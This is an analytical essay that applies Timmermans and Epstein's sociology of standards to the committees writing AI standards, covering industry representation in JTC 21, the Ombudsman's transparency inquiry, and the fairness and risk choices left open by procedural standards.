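# Timmermans and Epstein's Sociology of Standards and the Making of AI Standards

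## What did Timmermans and Epstein argue about standards?

A standard is an agreed rule for making, naming, measuring or doing something the same way in different places. The dimensions of a shipping container are a standard, and so is the list of diseases that hospitals use to record a diagnosis. Sociologists are interested in standards because people often have to live with rules that others wrote.

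*A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (2010) reviews research on standards. Stefan Timmermans, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Steven Epstein, of Northwestern University, published it in the *Annual Review of Sociology*. They collected no new data, drawing instead on other people's studies and a few of their own. The article never mentions AI, but it is relevant because committees now write standards for AI systems, and the European Union has tied some of those standards to its AI law.

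Timmermans and Epstein write that standardization raises questions about democracy, even though it can look politically neutral. They ask how anyone can hold the makers of standards accountable, who benefits, and which standard should take priority when two conflict. They also ask how much evidence a standard needs, who should set it, and, following the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, what it means to be nonstandard in a world that relies on standards.

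Timmermans and Epstein follow Star and her co-author Geoffrey Bowker in defining standardization as the building of uniformities across time and space through agreed rules. These rules usually cover several workplaces or communities and have the backing of an outside body, such as a professional association or the state. Some social norms are hard to distinguish from standards, but the review deals mainly with formal standards, whose adoption historians can trace.

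It sorts them into four types:

- Design standards fix what a thing is made like, as with the size of a shipping container.
- Terminological standards fix what words mean. The International Classification of Diseases lets a clerk in one country add up deaths that doctors recorded in another.
- Performance standards fix a result, such as the highest complication rate that a hospital may accept for an operation.
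- Procedural standards fix the steps to take, as in a guideline that tells a doctor what to do when a patient has certain symptoms.

The type of standard matters. An organisation can follow every step of a procedural standard and still produce something bad, because the standard doesn't specify the result. A performance standard does specify the result, and leaves the method open.

### Creation and resistance

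Timmermans and Epstein follow standards from creation and resistance through implementation to outcomes. They admit that this division is a convenience, since people create much of a standard while supposedly just implementing it.

Creating a standard is mostly bargaining. One person could in theory write a standard, but it has no effect until others adopt it. Scientists and engineers bring technical knowledge, and over the past 150 years the initiative has often come from industry and trade. American railways could not form a national network until companies agreed on the width of the track. Two trade organizations settled the standard gauge in 1886, and automatic couplers and air brakes in 1893. The electrical industry had few competitors and standardized quickly, while the fragmented chemical industry standardized only after companies consolidated. During the First World War, the US government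 pushed for standard parts and simpler products, and smaller manufacturers disappeared as stronger corporations took over.

Much of the bargaining now happens inside permanent organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These organisations promise the best solution to a recurring technical problem, reached by consensus and in the name of the general public, but the studies in the review describe compromises and bitter power struggles. A country with a long tradition of writing standards, such as Britain, can steer what ISO produces. One leading psychiatrist strongly influenced the DSM-III, the 1980 edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual.

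The make-up of a committee biases the standard it produces, which Timmermans and Epstein call inevitable. They think this bias may matter less for a technical standard in telecommunications than for a standard of medical treatment, where drug companies pay for the evidence and for the committee members' research. The public that has to live with the standard usually has no direct representative. They advise researchers to identify everyone who takes part, and then everyone who could reasonably be expected to take part but doesn't.

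People left out of setting standards can fight back. When the World Wildlife Fund helped found the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, the council gave environmental, social and industry groups a chamber each. The forest industry objected that those who bear the cost of a standard should write it, and it set up competing organisations.

The fullest case of resistance comes from Epstein's book on medical research, *Inclusion* (2007). By the 1980s, American health advocates were objecting that researchers treated a white, middle-aged man as the standard human, and that doctors therefore knew too little about how drugs worked in women, ethnic minorities, children and the elderly. The advocates won new policies requiring researchers to include such groups and measure the differences between them.

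The advocates' revolt against the standard human led to a set of standard subtypes, with separate standards for men and women, and for Black and white patients. Epstein calls this niche standardization, which means setting standards by social group rather than using one standard for everyone or treating patients case by case.

Unless efficiency or safety is the explicit aim, this bargaining may not produce the cheapest, safest or most advanced option. Timmermans and Epstein give the clumsy QWERTY keyboard as an example. A committee may settle on the lowest common denominator, adopt what the strongest party wants, reach a real compromise, or write down what most of its members already do.

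### Implementation

A standard needs more than a finished document to work. Timmermans and Epstein use the word "script", borrowed from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich, for the roles, skills, tools and conditions that a standard assumes its users will have. If the actual roles, skills, tools or conditions differ from the script, the standard may fail or turn into something else. A small oversight can be enough. In 1999 NASA lost a $125 million Mars orbiter because of a mismatch between metric and imperial units.

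Keeping the volt the same everywhere takes work, even when nobody objects to it. The review quotes a 1993 study by Joseph O'Connell of the standard cells that carried the volt from one laboratory to another. Each cell travelled in a box with gold-plated terminals and its own climate control. Technicians had to carry some cells by hand, because the cells could not tip more than 45 degrees. On arrival, staff put the cell in an oil bath at the right temperature and let it settle for up to four weeks. Connecting a cell to a measuring instrument also lowers its voltage slightly, so a cell keeps its value best when people hardly use it.

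Standards for organisations depend on auditors, much as the standard volt depends on equipment such as oil baths. In 1987 ISO issued ISO 9000, a set of quality-management standards based on the idea that a well-ordered, well-documented production process will yield good products. The wording is broad, so companies hire consultants to interpret it and certifiers to confirm that the companies comply. The consultants then need training and joint audits so that their judgements match.

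Users also need a reason to adopt a standard. Compliance is voluntary in principle, but governments can write a standard into regulations, trade organisations can require it of exporters, and software makers can build it into their tools. Tests of statistical significance spread through sociology largely because software included them.

Users also change the standards they adopt. The best evidence is from medicine. In the research that Timmermans and Epstein review, clinical guidelines had little effect on doctors' decisions, and doctors who did use standard protocols adjusted them. Cancer specialists switched between research protocols according to what they thought a patient needed, and clinicians who treated diabetes adapted the guidelines to what each patient could manage.

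Timmermans and Epstein argue that standards work only because people adapt them in use. No rule can spell out all the work of following it, so users have to fill the gaps, and a loose standard may work better than a rigid one. Too much adaptation, however, can defeat a standard's purpose. UNIX was the obvious candidate for a standard operating system in the 1980s, but so many designers worked on different versions that computers running it lost the compatibility a standard was supposed to provide.

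### Outcomes

"Countless standards do nothing," Timmermans and Epstein write. Others have a different effect from the one on paper. By 2006 more than 775,000 firms worldwide held ISO 9000 certificates, but the number of certificates was a poor guide to how Japanese companies were managed. Cornelia Storz, who studied the standard in Japan, found that many companies complied only formally, paying for the audit as a marketing move and leaving their management unchanged. The certificate could be a useful signal to the market even where company officials thought of it as an "empty shell".

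Some standards do reorder social life. The political scientist James Scott traced how states introduced permanent surnames, uniform weights and measures, and land surveys, which let officials count, tax and administer people whose local customs they had been unable to interpret. In Scott's account, this often helped make disasters of central planning possible.

The review sets a South African case beside Scott's. In the early 2000s, health activists who wanted to get antiretroviral drugs to people with HIV met the prejudice that uneducated people in poor countries could not keep to a schedule of several drugs. Doctors Without Borders and local AIDS activists answered that the necessary knowledge could be reduced to simple codes that nurses, laypeople and patients could use. They handed out thousands of plastic pillboxes with 14 compartments, one for each morning and evening of the week. The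 rigid, uniform routine helped patients take charge of their own treatment.

### Why "not a standard world"?

The review's title refers to this mixed record. Standards are everywhere, but they have not made the world uniform. Users adapt every standard somewhat to their local setting, and when circumstances change, the standard goes out of date or people alter it. Standards also have no fixed political direction, since Scott's surveys strengthened officials while the pillboxes strengthened patients.

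This is why Timmermans and Epstein reject two familiar stories about standards. The first is dehumanization, the fear that standards make life drab and uniform, which the sociologist George Ritzer called "McDonaldization". The usual example is Frederick Taylor's scientific management, which tried to standardize how people worked. Timmermans and Epstein point out that workers rejected Taylor's time management and set their own pace. Businesses have also moved from mass products towards products for particular groups, though these require standards too. A shopping-mall food court, for example, offers many cuisines, but the selection is much the same in every mall.

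Timmermans and Epstein argue that every standard favors some people, things or values at the expense of others. Air bags designed around a standard body, for example, have crushed smaller people. But Timmermans and Epstein object to treating such harm as the only effect of standards, or as something known in advance.

The other story is globalization, in which standards join the world into a single economy. Timmermans and Epstein respond that voluntary standards are weak, since organisations contest them and there are few effective ways to compel compliance unless a third party enforces them. International standards can ease trade by lowering national requirements, but they can also obstruct it by raising requirements or imposing irrelevant ones.

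### How far does the framework reach?

Timmermans and Epstein's review is a useful guide to what researchers should study, including who sits on a standards committee, who audits compliance, and how people quietly work around the rules. But as a theory it predicts little. The four results it lists for a committee (lowest common denominator, victory of the strongest, compromise, existing practice) cover nearly everything that could happen, and it gives no conditions that make one more likely than another. The advice to balance flexibility against rigidity has the same weakness, since we know that UNIX was too flexible only because it failed. The closest thing to a prediction, that concentrated industries standardize faster than fragmented ones, rests on a comparison of two industries.

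The review's call for case-by-case study is also in some tension with its general claims. It says that the changes standards bring about rarely last, yet it also says that standards have an inertia that makes them costly to change. American trains, for example, still run on the gauge adopted in 1886. And because the evidence is a collection of case studies, it does not show how common each outcome is.

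The sociologists Loconto and Demortain (2017) make a different criticism in *Standardization as Spaces of Diversity*. They think the review still treats standardization as too linear, with a distant committee setting a standard, local people accepting, resisting or adapting it, and the process ending there. They argue that this sequence can't explain why standards keep multiplying. They propose three connected "spaces" that exist at the same time. In the first, standards in the making, experts and interested parties negotiate a text. In the second, standards in action, users and inspectors interpret and apply that text in a particular place. In the third, standards in circulation, people in other places combine the standards with others, reinterpret them and send proposals back for the next revision. In their view, standardization controls and frames diversity but also keeps producing more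 of it.

Their example is tea. The Rainforest Alliance's farming standard began in Costa Rica in 1992. In 2007 and 2008 its experts met with Unilever's tea experts, who had a monopoly on knowledge of conventional tea growing, and together they wrote a version for tea at Unilever's plantation in Kenya. The plantations passed their audit in 2008 with more than 80% compliance. On the plantations, "sustainable agriculture" came to mean mainly listing native species and recycling plastic bottles. The listing also led plantation managers to notice that local people were stripping bark for traditional medicine, which the standard did not cover, and the negotiations that followed changed what "local community engagement" meant in practice. The standard then spread to other countries and competed with a rival, UTZ, until the two organisations announced in 2017 that they would combine their standards.

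The criticism is partly unfair, since Timmermans and Epstein themselves say that their phases blur and that standardization often leads to more standards. Loconto and Demortain add that the people who use a standard can shape its next edition. One short case about tea can't show how often that happens, but it gives researchers a reason to check whether anybody revises a standard in light of its use and, if so, whose experience counts.

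### Three bodies that write AI standards

The review predates the two committees that now do much of the formal work on AI standards, and no established study seems to apply it to them. A US government agency also has a large part in the work.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the international committee on AI standards, created in 2017 by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes, and most of their standards are behind a paywall, according to Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). SC 42's members are national standards bodies. In September 2025 it had 49 participating and 26 observing members, with more than 800 individual experts (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, 2025). By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on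 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. In Timmermans and Epstein's terms, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI concepts, is a terminological standard, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI, is mainly a procedural one.

JTC 21, created in 2021, is the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, and part of the committee's job is to adopt suitable international standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Its members are also national standards bodies. Portail Qualité counted 18 published standards and 35 in development in July 2026.

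Some of JTC 21's output consists of harmonised standards that support the EU AI Act. The regulation on EUR-Lex defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that a European standards body adopts at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The committee's first standard supporting the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Following it has carried legal weight since October, when the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

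The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency with its own staff, unlike the committees, which have member countries. Its slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, distinguish the voluntary guidelines it publishes from standards, which a recognised body approves by consensus. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to putting principles of AI governance into practice, is one of the guidelines, though it would probably count as a standard under Timmermans and Epstein's looser definition. NIST also contributes to SC 42's projects and supplies the editor for a planned standard on reporting AI incidents. It is also trying out what it calls "zero drafts", in which it chooses a topic, collects public comments on an outline and then a draft, and gives the text to a formal standards body at an advanced stage.

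## Who writes AI standards, and who is missing?

Timmermans and Epstein advise looking for absentees as well as participants. This is difficult for AI standards because the European committee, JTC 21, does not publish its members' names. Most of what outsiders know about its membership comes from interviews, LinkedIn profiles and an inquiry that the European Ombudsman closed in November 2026.

### Getting a seat and a vote

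A company cannot join JTC 21 directly because the committee's members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the advocacy group Corporate Europe Observatory, describes how experts take part. An expert joins a national body, pays its membership fee and asks for a place in the country's delegation. The national body also runs a "mirror committee" on AI, whose members agree on the country's position. The delegation presents that position to JTC 21 and votes.

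Experts draft standards in working groups, where they represent themselves and their employers instead of their countries and proceed by consensus. A company can therefore help write a draft and later help decide, in a mirror committee, how a country votes on it. Before the final vote, anyone can comment on the draft through a national body. Voting in SC 42, the international committee, is also by country.

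A firm with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that company experts defended comments from colleagues in another country's delegation. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, described how a large firm could use this: "I would send my best people to Germany, France, and then echo everywhere." Speakers at JTC 21 meetings give only their name and country, so one company's position may sound like agreement between countries. An anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to "have the same line manager".

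Some interviewees also suspected large firms of paying consultants to speak for them in countries where the firms have no office. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

Multinationals can easily afford the membership fee. Smaller participants struggle more with the time and the other costs, such as travel and hotels, which experts typically pay for themselves. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that attending the meetings while consolidating everyone's feedback was a full-time job, and an expert from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents.

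EU law tries to compensate for this by giving four interests a right to representation. Small Business Standards (SBS) represents small firms, ANEC consumers, ECOS the environment and ETUC workers. None of the four can vote, but all receive EU funding. The European Commission puts the yearly average at €1.65 million for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. The Commission says this funding mostly offsets the organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory says it is often insufficient. The figures don't show who is right about AI, because they cover all of each organisation's standards work.

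### Counting the members of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the committee's secretariat for a list of participants and got no answer, so it made its own. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference and speaker profiles. The final list had 143 people.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
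|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The last row is simply what remains after subtracting the other groups from the total. Corporations and consultancies together make up 55%.

This is a rough count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns on the issue, and it relies mostly on what people say about themselves. It is also incomplete, since the Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. Some kinds of members seem likely to report themselves more than others, because a consultant who sells expertise in AI standards has much more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a civil servant does. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to assume such a difference.

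The evidence on mirror committees is firmer because a few national bodies publish their membership lists. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. Industry also held more than half the seats in Britain and France. Civil society had two of the 89 members in Britain and 4% in France. These figures arguably matter more than the LinkedIn count because the mirror committees decide how countries vote.

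So the evidence for an industry majority in early 2025 is fairly good, but the evidence that Big Tech dominated by headcount is much weaker. More than half of the corporate representatives in the LinkedIn count worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American ones, which is roughly as many representatives as civil society had. Four represented Chinese companies, all from Huawei. If a handful of American firms do dominate JTC 21, as several interviewees believe, they must do so by some means other than the number of people they send.

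In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission initially acknowledged that most participants came from industry and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added, without giving figures, that experts from civil society were clearly more numerous than for other product-safety laws. Even if that's right, the comparison is undemanding, because earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys, and the AI Act's are the first that explicitly address fundamental rights.

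A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It still held no official statistics, but it cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. It did not report how many people had answered, or how many fell into each category.

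Both claims could be true. Corporations account for 38% of the people in the LinkedIn count, so industry has a majority there only if consultants are counted as part of it. If self-employed consultants described themselves as independents in the questionnaire, much of the contradiction would disappear. The disagreement would then be about whom the consultants work for, which JTC 21 does not require them to disclose.

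### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the people drafting harmonised standards, require consultants to disclose their clients, and make minutes and working documents public. It also asked for a better balance of interests. The Commission already applies rules of this kind to its own expert groups.

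The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would be making "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk AI, as well as technical ones. She asked how many JTC 21 members came from each sector, and asked to inspect a list of their names and employers.

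The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, and that the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct commits participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. It also argued that draft standards are not yet part of EU law, so the public has no overriding claim to see them, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

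It also rejected the expert-group rules because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that make AI systems and know most about them. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but it gives little reason to keep them undisclosed, since JTC 21 could publish everyone's employer without excluding anybody.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work, but wrote that important issues remained, particularly about transparency. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled on public access to finished harmonised standards, but not on access to minutes or lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June to find out whether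 the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision of 25 November, in which Anjinho found no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

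The European Ombudsman announced the decision two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which a reader could easily take for a defeat for the Commission, although the finding was in its favour. The decision came too late to open up the drafting of EN 18286, which the Commission had already cited in October.

### Who is missing

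Galvagna (2023) interviewed JTC 21 experts and civil society organisations for *Inclusive AI governance*, an Ada Lovelace Institute paper that helps to explain why so few people from outside industry take part. Most of the experts thought the barriers to meaningful participation were prohibitive. They mentioned the time it takes, the opaque and complicated procedures, and the dominance of industry voices. The sample was small, partly because secrecy about membership made experts hard to find. At a workshop for civil society groups, few participants felt they knew enough about standards and AI to contribute actively.

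Gornet (2025) also interviewed JTC 21 experts for *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Large companies had the resources to send teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money and were often frustrated. The thesis also examines whether the procedures are really too complex or newcomers just need time to learn them.

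These findings match what Corporate Europe Observatory heard, but there are so few non-industry experts that the three may have talked to some of the same people.

The four interests with a right to representation also don't include human rights or equal treatment, which is odd for standards that are supposed to protect fundamental rights. Some groups that work on these issues attend anyway. The November 2025 meeting of JTC 21 had around 200 registered participants, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) lists Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights among those who attended. Other non-profits, such as SaferAI, came as members of national delegations. That route may well be better, since national delegations have votes and the four accredited organisations don't.

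An organisation with a guaranteed place in standard-setting may not take an active part. The Commission describes ANEC as having experts in every working group, but says ECOS, which represents environmental interests in JTC 21, seems to monitor the work without joining the technical discussions. Job applicants, benefit claimants and migrants, whom AI systems may wrongly reject or flag, have no organisation of their own with a guaranteed place. They depend on unions, equality bodies and similar groups to consider their interests.

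The trade unions have tried to widen access from inside. JTC 21 set up an Inclusiveness task group in January 2023 at the initiative of ETUC and SBS, and ETUC has chaired it since. The group meets monthly, publishes a free newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and produced the questionnaire on diversity. But the confidentiality rules limit what it can share. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. The questionnaire results and the group's proposals for improving inclusiveness are on a platform that requires a login.

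Galvagna proposed giving more kinds of organisation a right to take part, paying for more individual experts, and creating a central hub to support them, but doubted that this would be enough. More civil society experts would bring other viewpoints, but they would have no more authority than the engineers to decide what a vaguely worded law requires. Galvagna therefore also suggested that the Commission write some specifications itself.

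### Whose text prevails?

Counting who attends may not show who shapes the text. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Much may therefore depend on who supplies the first draft. Shrishak explained that work often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it as the starting point. If the final standard stays close to that policy, the company has less to change.

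Companies can also gain influence through the offices their employees hold. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. This gives them a say in how the national committee reaches its position and in how forcefully the delegation argues for it. They don't control the country's vote, though, because a head of delegation has to present the position agreed at home. Small businesses also have a leading role. The European Commission notes that SBS, the small-business organisation, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are some of the main standards for the AI Act.

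The best-documented test of influence is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. A Microsoft employee edited it in SC 42 and then became editor of the corresponding project in JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality-management standard for the AI Act. Other experts objected that it deals with organisations, while the Act regulates products. They eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from the rest. The dispute delayed the start of the work by over a year.

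The Commission also ruled 42001 unsuitable, partly because of how the standard treats risk. JTC 21 eventually published a separate European standard, EN 18286.

The supporters of 42001 had the advantage in presence and expertise, but the standard lost at least partly because of the Commission, which has no vote. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and they don't draft anything. But the Commission decides which standards to cite in the Official Journal, and a harmonised standard that it refuses to cite loses most of its value to companies. Timmermans and Epstein's account of how standards are created concentrates on the bargaining among those who write them. In this case, an outside body observed the bargaining and could reject the result.

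This is only one case, and the companies may have kept more than the outcome suggests. The line-by-line method allowed parts of 42001 to survive. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 had high or very high similarity to international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of those international standards, and six of the seven editors came from companies.

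### States and the international committee

That makes SC 42 important even for Europeans, and less is known about who takes part in it. People who worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42 was almost exclusively Big Tech. The group found no recent figures to check this against. A 2004 study of ISO standards in general found that industry and consultants made up half the participants and NGOs 3%. The four organisations with a right to representation in Europe have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and attending would double their workload.

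In January 2025 a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. Leading a group gave them considerable power because the leader decides when the group has reached consensus.

China has one vote in SC 42, as does the United States, and the chair's employer doesn't show that China runs the committee. A company's interests are separate from its home country's here, and a multinational's staff can join through other countries' delegations. Huawei's four people in JTC 21 could do this even though China is not a member. These facts don't show how often the Chinese or the American delegation gets its wording adopted.

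The rivalry has nonetheless influenced how Europe organises its own work. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act and left out a third European body, ETSI, reportedly because the Commission thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. The CEN and CENELEC committee, JTC 21, is still not all-European. One of its experts described meetings with no other European in the room, or none who represented a European interest.

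The US agency NIST lets people comment on its zero drafts without joining a national body or paying a fee. This opens up early drafting, which outsiders cannot see in JTC 21. But NIST's staff decide what to do with the comments, and the standards body that receives the draft can rewrite it in private. The zero drafts may also serve American interests. If Shrishak is right that whoever brings the first text frames the discussion, a government that brings an advanced draft has an advantage that equal voting doesn't remove.

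## What value choices do AI standards contain?

The experts in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 disagreed about its content as well as who should write it. Few AI standards state value choices openly. Most specify the steps an organisation should take, so the value choices are mainly in the definitions of terms and in the decisions left to the organisation.

### Mostly procedures

Timmermans and Epstein's four types fit the main AI documents fairly well. The terminological standard ISO/IEC 22989 covers bias and fairness among other concepts. Under ISO/IEC 42001, which is mainly procedural, an organisation has to adopt an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess risks and keep checking the results. The ISO/IEC 24029 series is also procedural but more technical. It describes how to assess whether a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, still works when its input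 changes slightly, as with a blurred camera image. It doesn't set the level of robustness that a medical scanner or a driverless car must reach.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) also reads much like a procedural standard. In the core text, NIST asks organisations to document who is responsible for managing AI risks, train their staff, and have executives take responsibility for decisions about those risks.

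Design standards are less common. Roberts and Ziosi note in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that there has been little demand for them because AI systems from different companies, unlike railway tracks, mostly don't have to fit together. Performance standards with a numerical pass mark also seem to be rare.

Committees have practical reasons to require testing for bias without setting a pass mark. They work by consensus, and it is easier to agree that companies should test than to agree on what result is good enough. The same standard may also have to cover a hospital and a bank, which may need different pass marks. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write, and a pass mark might be out of date by then. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees added that standards bodies started out measuring devices and have little experience with social questions. They therefore tend to discuss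 proper procedure and not the ethical question.

EU law also leaves some choices open. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that EU product law sets "essential requirements" and gives manufacturers some flexibility in how they meet them. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If a harmonised standard then requires the company to determine and document the appropriate level, the company makes the decision even though it has an interest in the answer.

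### Which equality counts?

A made-up example shows how much a procedural standard can leave open. An employer uses an AI tool to choose 72 people for interviews. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, of whom 60 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. Suppose that the tool can tell perfectly who is qualified. The employer could use any of these rules:

| Rule | Selected from A | Selected from B | Share of A's qualified | Share of B's qualified |
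|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select 80% of the qualified and nobody else | 48 | 24 | 80% | 80% |
| Select equal numbers, qualified first | 36 | 36 | 60% | 100% |
| Just meet the four-fifths rule, qualified first | 40 | 32 | 67% | 100% |

Under the first rule, every qualified person has the same chance of an interview, but group A's selection rate is twice group B's. Interviewing equal numbers from each group removes that gap, but the employer then turns down 24 qualified people from group A while interviewing six unqualified people from group B.

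The four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, treats a group's selection rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favored group's rate. Suppose 30% of one group and 60% of another are qualified, and 80% of the qualified people in each group are selected, but no one else. The selection rates are then 24% and 48%, which fails the test because the first is only half the second.

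The tool in the example makes no mistakes, so the conflict doesn't come from bad data or inaccuracy. If qualified people in both groups have the same chance of being selected, *q*, and unqualified people in both groups have the same chance, *u*, the selection rates are 0.6*q* + 0.4*u* in group A and 0.3*q* + 0.7*u* in group B. These rates are equal only if *q* equals *u*, in which case qualifications have no effect on selection.

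Corporate Europe Observatory argues that defining bias or fairness is not only a technical matter, and the arithmetic supports this. A statistician can show the employer that the two kinds of equality conflict, but not which one to give up. Even the numbers of qualified people depend on a judgement. If the employer's past ratings were prejudiced, or if group B had worse access to training, the gap between 60 and 30 partly results from earlier unfairness.

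A performance standard would specify which kind of equality a company must achieve. A procedural one may only require the company to choose a measure, explain the choice and record it, so two companies could follow the same standard and select different applicants. There are reasons to allow this, since different decisions may need different measures, and the record gives a regulator or a court something to examine. But a rejected applicant who hears that the company followed the standard doesn't know which measure it used.

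A definition can also favor one answer implicitly. According to Roberts and Ziosi, ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report on bias in AI systems, treats bias as a special case of an accuracy problem and doesn't deal directly with fairness. On that view, selecting only qualified people is easier to defend than selecting equal numbers from each group, which requires the tool to pick people it has correctly identified as unqualified.

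All three rules also depend on dividing applicants into groups, so Epstein's idea of niche standardization is relevant. Comparing the groups' selection rates only measures a difference, but selecting equal numbers from each group effectively sets a separate cutoff for each.

Whoever writes a standard also has to decide which groups to compare. A tool can produce similar results for men and women, and for Black and white applicants, but worse results for Black women. A standard that requires only separate checks by sex and by race would miss this.

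### Fairness in language models

Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers, studied whether international standards could make large language models (the systems behind chatbots) fairer. They interviewed a deliberately varied group of 50 experts on AI standards. Some wrote standards in the traditional bodies, some worked for competing organisations such as business consortia, and others used standards in government or companies. Roberts and Ziosi included these users because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them.

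The interviewees generally agreed that standards could play some role, but many doubted that standards bodies were equipped to deal with fairness. The more optimistic ones thought these bodies could give fairly abstract technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position. Others asked how one international standard could suit countries with different values and equality laws. One said that a standard based on the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK. That is one person's reading of the law, but it's plausible because British law generally forbids employers to choose a less qualified applicant to balance groups.

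Language models make the problem harder. In the hiring example, the employer can at least count interviews, but a chatbot produces text on almost any subject and may do harm by repeating a stereotype, even when no job or loan is at stake. Developers have well-researched ways to reduce bias in a system with one task, such as rebalancing the data or correcting the output. These methods are harder to apply to a model that has thousands of uses and changes often. Any bias in the model can also carry over into every product that other companies build on it. ISO/IEC TS 12791, which covers measures of bias and ways to treat it, does not specifically address language models.

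Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should stick to well-established problems and general management practices, and leave detailed technical specifications to more agile organisations, such as business consortia and government AI safety institutes. This makes sense given how slowly ISO works, but it wouldn't remove the value choices. Someone who writes a fairness test for a chatbot has to decide which answers are fair, and a business consortium may decide this with less outside scrutiny than an ISO committee.

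The interviews show the range of opinion among people who know the field, but not how common each opinion is, because Roberts and Ziosi selected interviewees for variety and mostly don't report how many held each view.

### Risk to whom?

The international standards and the AI Act clash most clearly over the definition of "risk". ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts that guide to AI. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

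Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects several hundred older applicants and none of them finds out. This may hardly affect the company's objectives, but the rejections still count as harm under the Act's definition.

The gap is narrower than the definitions suggest. An organisation can make fair treatment one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society. But the organisation still decides how much weight to give those effects.

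Josep Soler-Garrido and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed the international standards and found some of them inadequate for the AI Act. They objected in part that the ISO/IEC work on risk starts from the organisation's objectives, while the Act focuses on the people a product might harm.

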